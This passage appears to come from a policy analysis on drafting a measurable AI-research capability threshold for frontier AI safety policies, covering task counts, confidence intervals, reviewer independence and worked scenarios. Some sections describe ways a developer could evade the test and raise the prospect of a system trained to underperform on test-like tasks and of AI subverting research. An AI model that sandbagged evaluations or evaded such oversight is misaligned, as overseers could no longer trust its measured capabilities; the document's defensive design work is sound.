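| Substitute test | If the tasks leak or no longer resemble AI research, the reviewer uses the reserve, then any successor test of the same ability at similar cost. The old result stands in the meantime. | J&J's 510(k) milestones |
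| Amendment | The developer and a body it does not control must both agree. A change to the threshold applies only to systems whose training starts later. | OpenAI and Microsoft's renegotiations |

### Choosing what to count

The clause counts solved tasks because a reviewer can observe them but can't observe how fast research would have gone without AI. Counting tasks makes the clause narrower than the original sentence. A system that ran every experiment while people chose the direction might speed up research enormously and still fail half the tasks.

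The event has only one condition. *Calculating Pharma Earnout Damages* (Hu, Zutshi and Graham, 2025) advises buyers that adding conditions to a milestone can greatly reduce the damages they may owe for breaking their promise. Extra conditions similarly help a developer by making it less likely that an assessor will find the threshold met. If a threshold has four independent conditions and the assessor has an 80 percent chance of accepting each one, the chance of accepting all four is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent.

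The elicitation term names a product for comparison because Weinstein and colleagues warn that a description such as "priority products" invites disputes over which products it covers. The $4,000 budget equals the cost of a 40-hour week at $100 an hour. A developer that would pay a person that much for the work can hardly justify stopping a test after spending $100.

### Why the score needs a margin of error

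Suppose for a moment that the test has only 60 tasks and a system solves 27 of them, or 45 percent. With another 60 tasks of the same kind, it might have solved 23 or 32. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which underlying success rates are consistent with a result. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

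For 27 of 60, the interval is (0.482 ± 0.130) ÷ 1.064, or about 33 to 58 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, a trigger based on the score alone (the point estimate) would not fire at 45 percent, but one based on the upper end of the interval would. With ten times as many tasks and the same score, neither would fire.

| | 27 of 60 tasks | 270 of 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 45% | 45% |
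| 95 percent Wilson interval | 33–58% | 41–49% |
| Trigger on the score | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Trigger on the upper end | Fires | Does not fire |
| Lowest result that fires the upper-end trigger | 23 tasks (38%) | 276 tasks (46%) |

The next table shows how often each rule would give the wrong result for two hypothetical systems, whose true success rates on such tasks are 50 percent and 40 percent.

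| Mistake | Score, 60 tasks | Upper end, 60 tasks | Score, 600 tasks | Upper end, 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the 50 percent system | 45% | 3% | 48% | 2% |
| A false alarm about the 40 percent system | 7% | 65% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |

If the trigger uses the score, the public bears most of the error, because the rule misses a system exactly at the threshold nearly half the time. A developer with a dangerous system would also prefer a small test, because it is more likely to miss the system. If the system's real success rate were 55 percent, a 60-task test would miss it about 18 percent of the time, and a 600-task test less than 1 percent.

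If the trigger uses the upper end, the developer bears most of the error, but it can reduce that error by paying for more tasks. The main reason to prefer this rule is that it gives the developer, the only party able to improve the test, an incentive to do so.

The choice between the point estimate and the upper bound can decide whether a result crosses a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people with work relevant to biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied their scores by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the shortfall may have been chance. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That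 result would miss a threshold of 2 if the rule used the point estimate and cross it if the rule used the upper bound.

The formula assumes the tasks are independent. If a developer made 600 tasks by writing ten versions of each of 60, a system that solved one version would probably solve the other nine. The formula would then give too narrow an interval, because the 600 tasks would provide little more information than the original 60. The reviewer should therefore choose the tasks, or at least be able to reject near-copies.

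### Who may edit the verdict

A reviewer can have good evidence and still not control its own report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic could also edit the summary of METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved it. A seller would not accept an accountant whose finding the buyer could edit, even if the buyer rarely did.

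The choice of reviewer is less obvious. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm. It rates AI evaluators such as METR high on knowledge of AI and low on experience of compliance reviews, rates the four largest accounting firms the other way round, and suggests combining the two kinds of firm. Under this clause, an evaluator could run the test while an accounting firm checked that the records were complete. Anthropic's current policy usefully adds that a reviewer's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

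The anti-avoidance term is narrower than the one Auris negotiated, which barred J&J from basing any decision on the cost of the earnout. A ban that broad would prohibit a developer from deciding not to build a system because the safeguards would cost too much, and a safety policy should encourage that decision. This term therefore covers only how the developer prepares a system for testing.

The researchers' forecasts would help an arbitrator judge claims of avoidance, much as Alexion's early estimates helped Zurn value the lost milestones. But Hu and colleagues point out that documenting longer timelines can reduce a buyer's damages, so some companies will write records with a lawsuit in mind. It would be safer to collect the forecasts directly from the researchers and give them to the reviewer before the test.

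Outsiders also need time to notice amendments. The proposal by Anterola and colleagues, dated 20 July 2026, quotes the AI research threshold from version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had replaced that wording twelve days earlier. A developer could make such changes easier to follow by reporting one round of results under both the old and new wording.

### Running the clause through five events

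Weinstein and colleagues suggest including hypothetical situations in a contract and stating how its terms would apply to each. Working through these examples also exposes mistakes in the draft.

**The test set leaks.** A system solves 420 of the 600 tasks, and the developer then finds many of them in its training data. A leak raises scores, so a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a strong incentive to report one, and might even cause one to void a bad result. Under the clause, the old result stands until the reviewer has tested the system on the 200 reserve tasks. The upper-end rule then applies at 87 tasks solved, so a system that solves 90 has crossed the threshold and one that solves 80 has not. Because 87 is 43.5 percent of the reserve tasks, compared with the 46 percent required on the full set, the developer gains nothing from moving to the smaller test.

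**The developer splits one model into three.** Each specialist solves 160 of the 200 tasks in its own third of the test but only 20 of the other 400, so alone it scores 180 out of 600, or 30 percent. With each task sent to the right specialist, the three together solve 480, or 80 percent. The clause requires testing them together because its definition of a system includes combinations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain data may be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks. This clause would miss a single specialist like that, so a policy would need separate thresholds for areas such as biology.

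**The developer refuses to hand over records.** The tests run on the developer's computers, and it withholds the logs for 90 of the 600 tasks. The reviewer can confirm that the system solved 210 of the other 510, or 41 percent, which is below the threshold. But tasks without a usable result count as solved, so the total is 300 out of 600, and the system crosses the threshold. The reviewer's 15 days run from the date the records are due. A deadline that started only on receipt of the records would have helped Kixeye's former owners, but here it would let the developer delay the decision forever by sending nothing.

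**A rival releases a stronger model.** The test result doesn't change, because the clause never mentions competitors. It defines a system by the models the developer "has trained". If the definition said "can use", every developer that could buy access to the rival's model would cross the threshold on the day it came out. The developer can argue to the outside body that its safeguards are now pointless and propose different ones, but that argument can't change the score. The clause would be hardest to keep in force after this event, because both the company and its government might want to abandon the safeguards quickly.

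**The score falls just short before a launch.** The system solves 270 tasks, six short of the threshold, so the developer may go ahead. If its researchers had predicted 330, the reviewer should ask what went wrong and could refer the matter to the arbitrator. A drafter might want an automatic second test on fresh tasks after any near miss, but repeated testing makes it more likely that a system will cross the threshold by chance. A system with a true success rate of 45 percent has about a 33 percent chance of reaching 276 in one test and a 55 percent chance of doing so in at least one of two. The clause would therefore have to fix the number of tests in advance. It also doesn't specify how much further training before the launch would create a new system that needs its own test.

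### What other proposals would measure

Published proposals mostly agree that thresholds need numbers, but they disagree about what to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's policy a zero on quantitative targets for containing a dangerous model. Homewood and colleagues recommend turning promises into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". The elicitation term would then become questions such as whether every task received its full budget.

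Anterola and colleagues would measure the pace of progress. They looked for a minimum that would fit the existing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and arrived at progress of at least five times the trend pace for at least three months. OpenAI's policy refers to a fivefold pace for "several months", and Anthropic's to a doubled pace. Three months at five times the normal pace produce fifteen months' worth of progress, or twelve extra months. A year at double the pace also adds twelve months.

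Their test uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version, 16 points above a model released 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well short of five times.

This approach has an advantage over Anthropic's wording because it does not depend on how fast progress would have been without AI. Anterola and colleagues think faster progress justifies more safeguards whatever caused it. They also fix the baseline period, because a moving baseline could rise along with a steady acceleration and never show a break from the trend.

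But the calculation uses release dates. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 60 days, the same 16 points would have taken 194 days, and the ratio would have fallen to about 1.8. The proposal acknowledges that companies could delay a release to lower the ratio and suggests outside audits. Measuring from first internal use, as the clause above does, would remove most of the incentive to delay.

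The proposal is also inconsistent about uncertainty. Its suggested trigger for biological weapons would use the 90th percentile of simulated outcomes, which is similar to the upper-end rule, but its trigger for AI research uses a single ratio with no interval. A minimum that every company can accept may also be too weak to matter. METR's estimate of 1.9 is well below five, yet Anthropic decided in November that it had met its own threshold.

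Other researchers want to collect more kinds of evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, the share of the research budget spent on capital, and incidents in which AI subverts the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said which values of these measures should trigger a limit.

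Their own proposal tests people instead of models. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and those responsible must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they must stop work on it until they can, and repeated failures suspend their unit's authority to release anything. A developer could not pass by making its model look weaker. But the auditor would have to judge whether an explanation was adequate, which is no more exact than judging whether a buyer made reasonable efforts.

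### Objections to the clause

Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it moves from the danger that prompted it. The redrafted clause is open to this criticism, since solving week-long tasks is not the same as starting a runaway acceleration of AI research. The original sentence came closer to describing that danger, but a developer could have interpreted it in almost any way. A policy could use the test as a definite trigger and also require the developer, more broadly, to report signs of acceleration that the test misses.

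False alarms are likely under any cautious rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. If the safeguards are expensive and most alarms turn out to be false, companies will press for a weaker rule. Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A score in the uncertain range could then require tighter monitoring, with the most expensive safeguards required only once the lower end of the interval passed 50 percent. This would shift more of the risk of error back to the public, but with some protection in place.

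Training a system on tasks similar to the test would raise its score and make it cross the threshold sooner, so the greater worry is that a developer would train it to do badly on anything that resembles the test. Keeping the tasks secret makes that harder but not impossible. The reviewer could also compare the score with the company's own records of how much of its research AI leads. If that share rose from 26 to 60 percent while the test score stayed flat, the test would probably be missing some of the system's capability.

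A large developer could afford this. Paying people $100 an hour to complete 800 tasks once, to confirm that each takes about a week, would cost $3.2 million. Running the 600 main tasks at the full budget would cost up to $2.4 million more. The total would be at most $5.6 million, or 0.56 percent of a $1 billion research budget. Developers that used the same test set could share the $3.2 million. Homewood and colleagues point out that some costs of a review stay the same whatever its scope, so they would take up a larger share of a small company's budget.

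Speed is harder to fix. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace took more than eleven weeks. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the report accompanying Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, ten weeks later. A review that long would finish after the next model had arrived. The clause allows eight weeks from first internal use, which is feasible only because the reviewer has the tasks ready and answers a single question. The annual compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues recommend could check whether a developer follows its procedures, but would come too late for deciding whether a particular system may launch.

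Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would save the weeks a reviewer now spends learning how the developer works and requesting records. It would also put reviewers in daily contact with the people whose launch they might delay, so conflict-of-interest rules would need to cover job offers as well as money.
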